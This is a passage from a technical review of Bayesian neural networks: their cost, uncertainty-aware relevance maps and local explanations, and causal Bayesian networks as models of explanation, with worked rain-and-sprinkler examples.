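| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on CIFAR-10 | over 100,000 | 720 | 720 |

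The last row is an estimate from Izmailov and colleagues' experiment on 512 chips. The experiment took about 61 million passes over the training data, including those used for discarded samples, whereas ordinary training of such a network typically takes a few hundred.

Papamarkou and colleagues (2024) write that quantifying uncertainty should take only as much computation as training a single network, because otherwise it might be wiser to use the computation for better predictions. This standard is demanding, but they also call it a misconception that Bayesian networks are inherently slow, and several methods come close to meeting the standard.

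According to Papamarkou and colleagues, applying the Laplace approximation after training adds only about as much computation as a few passes over the data. Keeping the computation that low requires simplifying the curvature. ResNet-50, a common image network, has 25 million weights, so a full table of their covariances would have about 600 trillion entries. Most users therefore ignore the majority of the correlations or treat only the last layer as uncertain. Antorán Cabiscol avoided both simplifications by replacing the trained network with a linear approximation and drawing samples from its posterior with stochastic gradient descent, the standard method for training networks. This let him model correlations among all the weights of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, which to his knowledge nobody had done before.

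Shen and colleagues reported in 2024 that a variational method called IVON matched or beat Adam, a standard training algorithm, on networks including the language model GPT-2, while using nearly the same computing resources. For each weight, Adam stores a number that it uses to set the size of the weight's steps. IVON instead stores an estimate of curvature, which also gives the width of the bell curve representing uncertainty about the weight, so the variance takes no extra memory during training. Averaging predictions over several samples of the weights still takes more computation.

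**Posteriors over adapters.** People often adapt a large language model by freezing its weights and training a small low-rank adapter. The adapter for a weight matrix is the product of a tall, thin matrix and a short, wide one. If the original matrix has 4,096 rows and columns and the shared dimension is 8, the adapter has 65,536 weights, compared with 16.8 million in the original. A posterior over so few weights is much easier to approximate. *Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) approximated one for models with up to 30 billion weights. Training took about 1.2 times as long as for an ordinary adapter, and calibration error fell by up to 84%, with similar accuracy.

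It is less clear that this requires a posterior. Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026) found in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* that temperature scaling, which adjusts a single number after training, was often competitive on the familiar data that earlier papers had used. They point out that many of those tests left little to learn; on one set of science questions, adaptation raised accuracy only from 91.2% to 91.8%. In another test, all the methods converged to similar performance as the training set grew. An adapter's posterior also covers only what the model learned during adaptation. The frozen weights keep single values, so a mistake from pretraining may well appear in every sample.

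**Low-rank networks.** *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (Toure and Stephens, 2026) applies a similar factorization to whole networks trained from scratch. It writes each weight matrix as a product of two thin matrices and puts a separate bell curve on each of their entries. For a matrix with 1,000 rows and columns and a shared dimension of 40, this takes 160,000 numbers, compared with 2 million for separate bell curves on every weight and 5 million for an ensemble of five. Weights that share a factor also become correlated, which separate bell curves on the weights don't allow. The networks used up to 33 times fewer parameters than an ensemble of five and detected unfamiliar inputs much better than standard variational inference, but ensembles sometimes had better log loss on familiar data.

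In *Sampling Parallelism for Fast and Efficient Bayesian Learning*, Özdemir, Streit and colleagues (2026) divided the samples needed at each training step among several processors. Doubling both samples and processors left the running time almost unchanged. For a fixed amount of work, the usual approach of dividing the data was faster. Parallel sampling shortens training time and reduces the memory each processor needs, but it requires more processors.

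Bayesian methods have not changed how companies train large language models. In May 2026, Papamarkou and colleagues wrote that these methods had not yet produced major breakthroughs there, whereas second-order optimization, which uses curvature to train faster, had recently brought gains. They described maintaining a full posterior over a language model's weights as "prohibitively expensive" so far. Many of these researchers have spent years developing Bayesian methods, so their assessment is fairly strong evidence about the state of the field. They still hope that Bayesian principles will help models keep learning after training, but are unsure whether this is achievable soon.

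### When the extra cost pays

The clearest savings come from fields where each label requires a long computation. An interatomic potential is a model that predicts the forces between atoms, and its labels come from quantum-mechanical calculations. Covering eight crystal structures of aluminum took 6,300 such calculations, each for more than 100 atoms. *Active Learning for Interatomic Potentials* (Chepkasov, Shapeev and Kvashnin, 2026) reviews more than 70 studies and concludes that active learning often reduces the number of calculations by a factor of ten when researchers build a potential for one particular system. Commonly, a simulation runs on the potential and pauses for a quantum-mechanical calculation whenever the uncertainty passes a threshold.

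This is good evidence for uncertainty-driven selection, though only some of it concerns Bayesian methods. Many of the studies used committees of three to eight networks, or measured how far a new arrangement of atoms lay outside the training data. Chepkasov and colleagues add that the field has no standard way to show that active learning beats a well-chosen random baseline. They also note that disagreement within a committee correlated only weakly with the true error in several comparisons.

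Whether active learning saves money can depend on the price of a label, even when the method works equally well. In the digits experiment, BALD needed 500 fewer labels to reach 5% error. At five cents each, those labels would be worth $25, which would hardly cover the cost of retraining the network dozens of times. At $100 each, for a specialist's opinion or a long calculation, they would be worth $50,000.

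The number of predictions also matters, because the saving in labels happens once, while averaging over ten sampled networks makes every later prediction take about ten times as much computation. A laboratory that runs a few thousand predictions can easily handle the extra computation, but a service answering millions of requests a day probably can't. The service could still use a posterior to choose its training examples, or an informative prior to find a single good network, and then run only one network for each prediction.

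## What uncertainty over weights explains about a prediction

Explainability is harder to test than accuracy or the number of labels saved, partly because people use the word for at least three things. Suppose a network predicts lung disease with probability 0.9 from a patient's record. A doctor may want to know how uncertain that prediction is, which entries in the record affected it, or why this patient is likely to be ill.

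A posterior over weights helps measure how sure the model is. If networks sampled from it all predict about 0.9, uncertainty about the weights adds little to the uncertainty of the prediction. The posterior can also indicate how far to trust an explanation of which inputs mattered. If yellow-stained fingers raise the predicted risk in 95 of 100 sampled networks, that reliance is probably not an accident of one training run.

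Uncertainty over the weights does not explain why the patient is ill. Smoking both stains fingers and damages lungs, so stained fingers predict disease, but cleaning them will not help. More records of the same kind would only make the posterior more certain that stained fingers predict disease. Explaining the illness requires a causal account of the disease, and explaining how the network computed 0.9 requires an analysis of its inner workings.

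### What a posterior says about parameters

In their section on misspecification and interpretability, Papamarkou and colleagues rely on averaging over model structures as well as parameter values. This can be informative in small models. Suppose three formulas for disease risk use age alone, age and blood pressure, and blood pressure alone, with posterior probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Age then belongs in the formula with probability 0.8 and blood pressure with probability 0.5. Someone who kept only the most probable formula would overlook blood pressure.

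The weights of a large network can't be interpreted in this way, as Papamarkou and colleagues partly concede. The problem is worse than they suggest, because swapping two units in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's output unchanged, and the usual prior gives both arrangements the same probability. So if every pixel feeds every unit of the first layer, the exact posterior for the weight from a given pixel is the same for every unit in that layer, and can't be used to tell what any particular unit does.

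Papamarkou and colleagues leave the question to future research, but others write as if it were settled. Sheinkman and Wade, for example, include a table that lists interpretability as "poor" for ordinary networks and "improved" for Bayesian ones, but their experiments measured accuracy, uncertainty and running time, not interpretability.

### A relevance map for each sampled network

A more promising approach is to examine inputs instead of weights. A relevance map scores each part of an input by its contribution to the prediction. One way to make such a map is occlusion, which covers part of the input and records how far the predicted probability falls. Another is layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the output score among the units of the layer below, then divides each unit's share among the units below it, and so on down to the pixels.

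Each network yields its own map, so a posterior over networks yields a distribution over maps. Bykov, Höhne and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks*, summarized that distribution as follows:

1. Draw about 100 networks from an approximate posterior.
2. Compute a relevance map of the same image for each network.
3. For each pixel, sort the scores and report a chosen percentile.

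*How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020), an earlier paper from the same group, explains that a pixel with a positive score at the 5th percentile has a positive score in 95% of the maps. Bykov and colleagues call the 5th-percentile map the intersection. The 95th-percentile map, which they call the union, also highlights pixels that mattered to only a small share of the networks.

The maps were tested on handwritten digits pasted onto random photographs, so that only the digit was relevant to the label. The first measure is the share of each map's positive relevance that falls on the digit. The second is a ranking score, the chance that a random digit pixel scores higher than a random background pixel. Guessing gives about 0.25 on the first measure and 0.5 on the second. The table gives averages over 10,000 images.

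| Map | Dropout: relevance on digit | Dropout: ranking | Ensemble: relevance on digit | Ensemble: ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 0.918 | 0.535 | not run | not run |
| Average map | 0.914 | 0.512 | 0.936 | 0.497 |
| 5th percentile | 0.988 | 0.170 | 1.000 | 0.156 |
| 95th percentile | 0.870 | 0.858 | 0.774 | 0.877 |

With dropout, averaging the maps did not improve on a single network. The percentile maps did better, but each on only one measure. The average map ranks pixels no better than guessing, probably because digit pixels get large scores of both signs while the background stays near zero. A low percentile would then score most digit pixels below the background, and a high one would score them above it.

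Bykov and colleagues also trained a network on images of lung tissue from 200 patients and compared its relevance maps with cancer cells that pathologists had marked. The ranking score was 0.653 for the ordinary map, 0.664 for the average and 0.720 for the 99th percentile. They suggest high percentiles for screening, where missing a small tumor is the worse error, and low percentiles for showing pathologists the areas whose relevance is most certain. *Bayes-PD* (January 2026) applied similar summaries to 100 sampled networks that predict protein binding.

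In another experiment, a network had learned to recognize horses partly by a watermark that appeared on many horse photographs. The watermark remained highly relevant even at the 5th percentile, which shows that the reliance was systematic rather than a quirk of one map. It also shows that agreement among sampled networks doesn't mean they are right for good reasons.

### When the average describes no network

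Suppose every horse photograph in the training data has the watermark and no other photograph does. Let m be 1 if the watermark is present and h be 1 if a horse shape is present, and otherwise 0. With σ the logistic function, consider three networks:

- A gives "horse" a probability of σ(10m − 5), using only the watermark.
- B gives σ(10h − 5), using only the shape.
- C gives σ(5m + 5h − 5), using both.

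All three give 0.993 when both features are present and 0.007 when neither is, so they fit the training data equally well. Here are their occlusion maps for a horse with the watermark:

| Network | Fall in probability without the watermark | Fall in probability without the shape |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0.99 |
| Average of A and B | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| C | 0.49 | 0.49 |

If the posterior is split equally between A and B, the average map shows equal reliance on the watermark and the shape. This describes C exactly but is wrong for both A and B, whose disagreement is visible only in the spread of the maps. For a horse without the watermark, A gives 0.007 and B gives 0.993. Their average is 0.5, the same as C's prediction. Both predictions carry 1 bit of uncertainty, but 0.94 bits of it are epistemic for the average of A and B, while all of it is aleatoric for C alone. One labeled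 photograph of an unmarked horse would practically settle the choice between A and B.

Chen, Yu and Muttaqi (2026), in *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation*, studied a network that recognizes faults in a power grid's voltage. They sampled three networks from a posterior around its trained weights, and all three correctly labeled a signal as flicker combined with a sag, a temporary drop in voltage. But the maps explaining that label differed on whether it was due to the flicker, the sag or both.

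For another signal, they sorted 500 maps into five groups. All the sampled networks labeled the signal correctly, but in some groups most of the relevance lay away from the actual fault. These may not be five distinct strategies, because the sorting method returns however many groups the user requests and the relevance shifted gradually from group to group. Grouping is still a useful addition to percentiles, which are calculated separately for each point and so cannot show whether two regions are relevant for the same networks.

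For some explanation methods, the average map describes the averaged prediction. Bykov and colleagues proved this for gradients and a few related methods, and it also holds for occlusion when the map records changes in probability. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) report in *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that it generally fails for the popular methods Grad-CAM and LIME.

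The *Unified Framework* paper also tested average occlusion maps on 7,500 artificial voltage signals with known fault locations. On the seven types of fault short enough for the test to be informative, an ensemble's map overlapped the fault more than a single network's did (0.30 compared with 0.26), but a slightly smaller share of its total relevance fell on the fault (0.15 compared with 0.17). The Laplace approximation and dropout made little difference.

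How much sampled maps differ also depends on the width of the posterior, which people often tune. In the same experiments, the Laplace posterior was so wide that the researchers multiplied its measured curvature by 17.5 billion, a factor chosen to make the network's confidence match its accuracy on held-out signals. For weights whose posterior width is determined by the data, this makes the posterior about 130,000 times narrower. A width that makes confidence match accuracy need not produce the right amount of disagreement between maps.

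### Stability and faithfulness

A relevance map is hard to trust if a tiny change to the image rearranges it. In *Resilience of Bayesian Layer-Wise Explanations under Adversarial Attacks*, Carbone, Bortolussi and Sanguinetti (2021) measured a map's stability as the share of its most relevant pixels that stayed the same after an attack. In one example, where an attack on a digit failed to change the label, the top 30% of pixels overlapped by 0.46 for an ordinary network and by 0.68 for the average map of a Bayesian one. Two random selections of that size would overlap by about 0.30.

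They attacked 500 test images from each of three collections. For images of digits and clothing, Bayesian maps were considerably more stable than those of ordinary or adversarially trained networks, even when the attacks targeted the map. On CIFAR-10 the improvement was modest. Their theoretical explanation extends the earlier theorem about canceling gradients. In the same limit, only directions along the data contribute to the average map.

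The comparison may have favored the Bayesian networks because the basic attack that Carbone and colleagues describe follows the average of the separate networks' loss gradients. Feng and colleagues later identified this choice as an error in the code for the original theorem. They re-tested labels and uncertainty but not maps, so it is unclear how much of the stability would remain under a better attack. Averaging 100 maps also smooths out random variation whether or not the networks are drawn from the posterior, so a stable average is weak evidence that the posterior is responsible.

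A stable map may still be unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't reflect what the network computed. A map that always highlighted the middle of the picture would have an overlap of 1 under every attack, yet contain no information about the network. Tests based on the known location of a digit or a fault don't measure faithfulness either. In the horse example, a faithful map of network A puts all its relevance on the watermark, so it would score zero on a test that measures how much relevance falls on the horse.

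Disagreement between maps is still informative, even if no single map is beyond doubt. Someone who sees maps from both A and B learns that the training data do not determine whether to rely on the watermark or the shape. But that is mainly a fact about the data. If a company uses only network A, B's map does not explain how A reached its answer.

Agreement between maps is harder to interpret, because the maps usually all come from one explanation method and share its flaws. Samples from around a single peak of the posterior may also miss networks whose maps would have differed.

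### Which inputs make a network uncertain

One can also try to explain the uncertainty itself. Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *Getting a CLUE*, look for a small change to an input that would make the network certain. For a badly written digit, it might be a corrected lower stroke. Changing pixels freely would not work, because meaningless adversarial changes can make a network certain too. CLUE therefore uses a second network that compresses an image x₀ into a short code z and can turn any code back into a plausible image x(z). It searches for the code that minimizes

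H(y | x(z)) + λ d(x(z), x₀)

where H is the uncertainty about the label y, d is the distance from the original image, and λ sets how much that distance counts. The search starts from the code of the original image and adjusts it in up to 35 steps. The explanation is the difference between the final image and the original.

No one knows the true uncertainty of a real photograph, so Antorán and colleagues trained a generator on real data and treated it as the truth. They trained Bayesian networks on artificial data from the generator and explained the most uncertain test cases, roughly 20% of the total. They then used the generator to check whether the changes each method suggested reduced uncertainty or error. Their score runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. For epistemic uncertainty on digits, CLUE scored 0.26, a method that replaces selected inputs scored 0.38, and a single step along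 the gradient scored 0.66. Results on data with fewer features were mixed. Across all ten tests, CLUE was best in four and tied in one.

Antorán and colleagues state that they make no explicit causal assumptions. CLUE might show that a network would be certain about a loan applicant if the recorded income were higher, but that would not mean a raise would make the applicant more likely to repay.

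One recommendation is to show an ordinary relevance map only when the network is confident, because the map of an uncertain prediction depends more on chance details of training. Later experiments support this. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) added irrelevant features to several data sets and found that explanations gave them substantially more weight when epistemic uncertainty was high. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) proposes withholding the map in such cases and stating that the model lacks training. This seems more honest than showing an unreliable map, but the person still doesn't learn which inputs mattered.

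It is hard to tell which method explains uncertainty best. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026) found that studies evaluate these methods in very different ways. Most of the studies change the inputs with the highest scores and track the effect on the uncertainty.

### Error bars on a local explanation

Some Bayesian explanations involve no posterior over the network's weights. LIME, a widely used method, explains one prediction by making many altered copies of the input, for example by hiding some regions of a picture, and running the network on each. It then fits a linear formula to the results, counting copies closer to the original more heavily. The formula's coefficients are the explanation. Because the alterations are random, two runs can give different explanations.

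Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, treat the coefficients φ as unknown and compute a posterior for them from the model

f(z) = φ·z + ε,  with the variance of ε equal to σ²/π(z)

Here z records which parts of the input are present, f(z) is the network's output, π(z) is the copy's closeness to the original, and ε is the error of the linear formula. The posterior can be computed exactly and is centered on LIME's usual estimate, so this method, BayesLIME, adds error bars with little extra computation. Halving their width takes about four times as many copies. BayesSHAP does the same for SHAP, which weights the copies so that the coefficients estimate each feature's contribution, as defined by a rule from game theory.

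To check the error bars, Slack and colleagues computed 95% intervals from 100 copies and treated the coefficients from 10,000 copies as the true values. Across 13 sets of cases, BayesLIME's intervals contained the true value 91% to 97% of the time, and BayesSHAP's did so 88% to 98% of the time. When they also chose the copies by how uncertain the formula's predictions for them were, explanations were on average 53% more stable under small changes to the input.

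The intervals measure how precisely we have estimated the best linear formula, which may still describe the network badly. Suppose a network answers yes if exactly one of two features is present. If all four combinations count equally, the best linear formula with a constant term predicts 0.5 for each. With more copies, the error bars shrink around two coefficients of zero, so a reader could conclude that neither feature matters, even though changing either one always flips the answer. BayesLIME estimates ε separately, and here that estimate would stay large, which is a useful warning. *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations* (2026) presents EAGLE, which gets narrower intervals by choosing more informative copies, but narrower intervals don't make a linear formula fit a nonlinear network.

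If one applies LIME to networks sampled from a posterior, the explanations vary for two reasons. For the score R of one input and weights w, the *Unified Framework* paper separates them as

Var(R) = Var( E[R | w] ) + E[ Var(R | w) ]

The first term is disagreement between networks, and the second is random variation in the explainer. Separating them requires several LIME runs per network. The paper's experiments used one run per network, so the spread in their LIME results combines both.

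### Tests with people

Antorán and colleagues tested whether CLUE helps people anticipate when a network will be uncertain. Participants saw one case the network was uncertain about and a comparison case it was certain about, then guessed whether it would be certain about a new case. The cases concerned law students' grades and criminal defendants' risk of reoffending. The participants were graduate students in machine learning, split into four groups of ten, and each answered 18 questions.

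| Source of the comparison case | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| CLUE | 82.2% |
| Chosen by a person | 62.2% |
| Chosen at random | 61.7% |
| One step along the gradient | 52.8% |

The advantage is large for such a small study, and it suggests that CLUE conveys real information about the network. But being able to predict a network's uncertainty doesn't necessarily help someone make better decisions with the network.

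Slack and colleagues asked 31 students and researchers to identify handwritten digits after hiding the parts that LIME or BayesLIME had rated most important. The participants' error rate was 30.7% with BayesLIME and 25.7% with LIME, so BayesLIME had picked out parts that matter more to people, though the network may have relied on other parts. The participants never saw error bars, so the study doesn't show whether displaying uncertainty is useful.

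Slack and colleagues leave for future work whether showing uncertainty helps people trust a model to the right degree. They cite evidence that people are often too eager to accept inaccurate explanations from machines. Error bars could reduce that tendency or make a bad explanation look more scientific. A direct test would give people the same predictions with and without the uncertainty and compare how often they decide correctly. It should include cases where the network is confidently wrong, because showing low uncertainty in those cases could make people's decisions worse.

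## How a causal Bayesian network is used to explain

Unlike a posterior over weights, a causal Bayesian network at least represents causal relationships, the kind of fact needed to explain why a patient is ill. In the lung disease example, its arrows would run from smoking to both the disease and the stained fingers.

*Causal Models*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, traces this way of representing causes to the biologist Sewall Wright's statistical work in the 1920s. It names two later books as particularly influential, one by Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines, and one by Judea Pearl.

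### From a graph to an intervention

The rules of probability let us write the joint probability of several variables as a product, by putting them in some order and conditioning each one on all those before it. If causes come before their effects in that order, the causal Markov condition makes the product much shorter. It states that each variable, given its direct causes, is independent of every variable that is not one of its direct or indirect effects. Each factor then needs to mention only the direct causes, which are the variable's parents in the graph:

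P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | pa₁) × … × P(xₙ | paₙ)

Here paᵢ stands for the values of the parents of variable Xᵢ. A Bayesian network without a causal reading uses the same formula, but its parents need not be causes.

The causal reading adds that each factor describes a separate mechanism, which can change without altering the others. The intervention do(Xⱼ = x) replaces only the mechanism that normally determines Xⱼ. It removes the arrows into Xⱼ from the graph and the factor P(xⱼ | paⱼ) from the formula. The other factors stay the same, except that Xⱼ is set to x wherever it appears as a parent.

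Murphy's sprinkler network shows how observing a variable differs from setting it. In the network, clouds make rain more likely and make the sprinkler less likely to be on. Seeing the sprinkler on therefore suggests a clear sky and lowers the probability of rain from 0.5 to 0.3. Switching the sprinkler on by hand deletes the arrow from the clouds to the sprinkler, so the probability of rain stays at 0.5.

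A further assumption, faithfulness, is that the distribution has no independences, conditional or otherwise, beyond those that follow from the causal Markov condition. Faithfulness helps in finding a graph from data, but isn't needed to calculate with a graph that is already trusted. According to *Graphical Causal Models*, violating it would require an "elaborate conspiracy" among the conditional distributions, which almost any change in one of them would destroy. Both assumptions can fail, but they are reasonable starting points for many systems.

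### Rain, a sprinkler and a wet pavement

Suppose that it rains with probability 0.2 and that a sprinkler is on with probability 0.3, independently. The pavement is wet if either occurs. Arrows run from rain and from the sprinkler to the pavement, so

P(rain, sprinkler, wet) = P(rain) P(sprinkler) P(wet | rain, sprinkler)

The pavement stays dry only if neither occurs, so P(wet) = 1 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.44. The probability of rain depends on what we see and do:

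| Situation | Probability of rain |
|---|---|
| We know nothing about the pavement or the sprinkler | 0.20 |
| We see that the pavement is wet | 0.45 |
| We see that the pavement is wet and the sprinkler is on | 0.20 |
| We see that the pavement is wet and the sprinkler is off | 1.00 |
| We wet the pavement by hand | 0.20 |

A wet pavement is evidence of rain. By Bayes's theorem, P(rain | wet) = 0.2 × 1 / 0.44, or about 0.45. This inference runs against the arrow, from an effect back to a possible cause.

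The fall back to 0.2 is called explaining away, and Murphy's wet grass was another example. Before we look at the pavement, learning whether the sprinkler is running doesn't change the probability of rain. If we know the pavement is wet and then learn that the sprinkler is running, the wetness no longer gives us extra reason to suspect rain, because the sprinkler is enough to account for it.

Wetting the pavement by hand is an intervention. It removes the factor P(wet | rain, sprinkler) and leaves P(rain) P(sprinkler), so the probability of rain is again 0.2. This is the same number as in explaining away, but here the reason is that the wetness was never evidence of rain or the sprinkler, because we produced it ourselves. The probability of the sprinkler therefore stays at 0.3, whereas seeing the pavement wet would have raised it to 0.68.

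Intervening on either cause changes the probability that the pavement is wet. Turning the sprinkler off lowers it from 0.44 to 0.2, and preventing rain would lower it to 0.3.

These predictions depend on the arrows. Another graph, with arrows from the pavement to both the sprinkler and the rain, and from the sprinkler to the rain, can represent exactly the same joint distribution if its probability tables are chosen suitably. It then gives the same values for the first four rows of the table. But it also implies that pouring a bucket of water on the pavement would raise the probability of rain to 0.45.

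Faithfulness rules this second graph out because nothing in the graph makes rain independent of the sprinkler. The two would be independent only if the sprinkler's direct effect on rain happened to exactly cancel the association that both get from the pavement. If we also assume that no hidden variable causes two of the three variables, the original graph is the only one that satisfies both conditions. In this example, someone with enough observations could therefore work out the direction of the arrows without turning the sprinkler on or off.

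### The most probable explanation

People may ask for an explanation of a network's structure, of how it arrived at its probabilities, or of why the observed facts (the evidence) came about. *Explanation Trees for Causal Bayesian Networks* (Nielsen, Pellet and Elisseeff, 2012) draws this distinction and concentrates on explaining evidence, as most of the theory does. The other two are easy to explain in the pavement example, since the arrows describe the structure and explaining away describes the reasoning.

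On one traditional account, the best explanation is the most probable assignment of values to all the unobserved variables, given the evidence. Given that the pavement is wet, the probability is 0.545 that the sprinkler was on and it did not rain, 0.318 that it rained and the sprinkler was off, and 0.136 that the sprinkler was on and it rained. The best explanation is therefore that the sprinkler was on and it did not rain, which is sensible.

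Under this account, irrelevant detail can change which explanation is most probable. Pearl himself gave the example of a patient who, given a symptom, is healthy with probability 0.8 and fatally ill with probability 0.2. If we add a variable for which of eight equally probable holidays the patient will take if healthy, the 0.8 is split into eight explanations with a probability of 0.1 each, and the fatal disease becomes the most probable explanation.

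Explaining with only some of the variables reduces this problem, but somebody then has to choose which ones. The account also doesn't use the direction of the arrows. If we observe rain and ask why it is raining, the most probable assignment will include a wet pavement, which is an effect of the rain.

### Reducing surprise

The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors started from the idea that people usually ask for an explanation because something surprised them. He imagines that we set aside our knowledge that E happened and keep as many of our other beliefs as possible. X then explains E if we do not already know X and learning it in that state would raise the probability of E. By this definition, rain explains the wet pavement because learning that it rained raises the probability of wet pavement from 0.44 to 1.

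On this account, a good explanation depends on what the person asking already knows. In one of Gärdenfors's examples, a Mr. Johansson has lung cancer after years of working in asbestos manufacturing. A friend who knows about his job needs to hear that asbestos often causes lung cancer, while a doctor who knows about asbestos needs to hear about the job.

*Defining Explanation in Probabilistic Systems* (Chajewska and Halpern, 2013; first presented in 1997) shows that an explanation must do more than raise the probability of what it explains. "The pavement is wet and a coin landed heads" raises the probability of a wet pavement to 1, so it would count as an explanation of the highest possible power. A symptom raises the probability of the disease that causes it, so it would explain the disease.

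They fix this by using a causal network. An explanation of E consists of values for variables that causally precede E, together with whatever part of the causal mechanism the person does not already know. This rules out explaining wet pavement by its own wetness, or a disease by its symptom.

Chajewska and Halpern compare explanations using two separate numbers, the prior probability of X and its explanatory power, P(E | X) / P(E). Rain and the sprinkler each have a power of 1 / 0.44, or about 2.27, but the sprinkler is the better explanation because it has the higher prior. The two together have the same power but a prior of only 0.06, so they rank below either alone, which shows how the ordering penalizes irrelevant additions.

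Sometimes one explanation has the higher prior and another has the higher power. Suppose a bag holds 99 coins that land heads 90% of the time and one that lands tails 90% of the time, and a coin drawn at random lands tails. The coin is still one of the 99 with a probability of about 0.92. But assuming so makes tails slightly less probable, so that explanation has a power of 0.93 and a prior of 0.99, while the odd coin has a power of 8.3 and a prior of 0.01. Chajewska and Halpern don't rank the explanations in such cases. That seems to me to describe the problem correctly, though a system that has to give one answer would need a further rule.

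Chajewska and Halpern also separate explaining a fact from explaining a belief. A wet lawn cannot explain why it rained, but it can explain why someone believes it rained, because seeing the lawn caused the belief. Similarly, explaining why a patient is ill is different from explaining why a system predicts the illness.

### Causal explanation trees

Nielsen and colleagues turned the causal requirement into an algorithm that presents several competing explanations as a tree. It works as follows:

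1. For each candidate variable, calculate how much information flows causally from it to the fact in question. The calculation uses the probabilities that the fact would have if one set the variable to each of its values.
2. Put the variable with the largest flow at the root, with a branch for each value.
3. On each branch, treat that value as an intervention and repeat the calculation for the remaining variables. Stop when the largest flow falls below a threshold.
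4. Label the end of each branch with the logarithm of the fact's probability under the branch's interventions, divided by its probability without them.

For the wet pavement, the flow is 0.45 bits from the sprinkler and 0.24 bits from rain, so the sprinkler goes at the root. The "on" branch ends without splitting on rain, because rain can add nothing, and its label is log₂(1 / 0.44) = 1.18. The "off" branch splits on rain. With rain the label is again 1.18, and without rain it is minus infinity, since the pavement would be dry. The tree thus gives two explanations, that the sprinkler was on or, if it was off, that it rained.

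Nielsen and colleagues compared their causal trees with non-causal methods on three small networks. In one, a drug lowers the recovery rate from 70% to 60% among men and from 30% to 20% among women. When a patient recovered, both the most probable explanation and an earlier, non-causal kind of tree gave the explanation that the patient was a man who took the drug. Such men made up half of those who recovered because men took the drug more often, but the drug had reduced their chances. The causal tree ranked being a man who didn't take the drug above being a man who did.

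In another network, which covered lung diseases, the non-causal tree explained an abnormal X-ray in a patient without lung cancer by shortness of breath and bronchitis, neither of which affects X-rays in that network. The causal tree explained it by tuberculosis, which does. These are clear improvements, but the researchers judged them by their own intuitions, and the correct causal arrows were supplied in advance.

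### What the person already knows

In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl (2008) define explanation in terms of what caused a particular event. They replace the probability tables with equations, such as "the pavement is wet if it rained or the sprinkler was on", and put the uncertainty into the background conditions that determine rain and the sprinkler.

Roughly, X is an actual cause of E if both happened and E would not have happened without X, possibly with some other variables set to values they did not have. Changing the other variables handles cases with more than one sufficient cause. If it rained while the sprinkler was on, the pavement would have been wet even without the rain. But with the sprinkler set to "off", the wetness depends on the rain, so the rain still counts as a cause.

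An explanation is then relative to the set of situations that a person considers possible. X explains E if it meets four conditions:

- E is true in every situation the person considers possible.
- Wherever X is true in those situations, it causes E.
- X has no unnecessary parts.
- The person considers it possible that X is true and possible that it is false.

Someone who sees only the wet pavement has three situations to consider: rain alone, the sprinkler alone, or both. "It rained" and "the sprinkler was on" each count as explanations, but "it rained and the sprinkler was on" does not, because either part is enough by itself. Mentioning the sprinkler explains nothing to someone who already knows it was on, and someone who knows about both the rain and the sprinkler needs no explanation.

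An explanation must name both causes if the effect needs both. In an example from Halpern and Pearl, two arsonists drop matches in a forest, which could also have caught fire from lightning. If one match is enough to burn the forest down, either arsonist alone is an explanation. If the fire needed both matches, the explanation must include both arsonists, because someone told about only one would look for the other.

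A strict definition like this rejects many ordinary explanations. "Victoria went to the Canary Islands" does not fully explain her tan, since it might have been cloudy there and she might have used a tanning salon. Halpern and Pearl call it a partial explanation and measure its goodness by the probability that the trip caused the tan, given that she is tanned and took the trip.

They also measure explanatory power by counting only the situations in which X causes E. A falling barometer makes rain much more probable, but its power to explain rain is zero because it never causes rain. This measure handles the direction of explanation better than any measure based on probabilities alone.

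### What would have been different

The philosopher James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* makes the possibility of intervention and manipulation essential to both causation and explanation, according to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock hold that an explanation provides the resources to answer "a variety of what-if-things-had-been-different questions".

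We can use the pavement network to calculate probabilities for such questions. Suppose we have seen that the pavement is wet, and ask whether it would have been wet with the sprinkler off. First, we update the probability of rain given the wet pavement, which gives 0.45. We then set the sprinkler to "off" and leave the rain as it was. Finally, we apply the equation for the pavement, which would now be wet only if it had rained, so the probability that it would have been wet is also 0.45. Without rain, that probability would be 0.68, and with neither rain nor the sprinkler, the pavement would certainly have been dry.

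The 0.45 is higher than the 0.2 we get by turning the sprinkler off on a day we know nothing about, because today's wet pavement is evidence about today's weather. We have to use that evidence when we work out what would have happened today.

On Woodward's view, these answers are all or most of the explanation. This would account for why a barometer reading predicts a storm but does not explain it, because moving the needle would not have changed the weather. It also connects explanation with a practical benefit, since somebody who knows what would have made a difference knows what to change next time.

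A sizeable network can be used to answer far more of these questions than anyone wants to ask. In *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025) propose choosing among causes by how much citing each one would help the listener. On their account, a speaker who says "because" claims that something was an actual cause, and the listener draws further conclusions from that claim. If a friend says she is tanned because she was in Rome, we can infer that it was sunny there. Harding and colleagues therefore reject most of Halpern and Pearl's conditions and expect the useful features of explanations to arise from ordinary conversation.

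For cases where the speaker does not know how the listener will use the answer, Harding and colleagues imagine a game in which the listener picks one variable to change and scores a point if the change would alter the outcome. On a random day, changing the sprinkler changes the pavement unless it is raining, so it succeeds with probability 0.8, while changing the rain succeeds with probability 0.7. Information about the sprinkler is therefore slightly more useful for controlling the pavement, even before considering that sprinklers are easier to control than the weather.

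### How much a hypothesis explains

Schupbach and Sprenger (2011), in *The Logic of Explanatory Power*, measure how far a hypothesis h reduces the surprise of a fact e:

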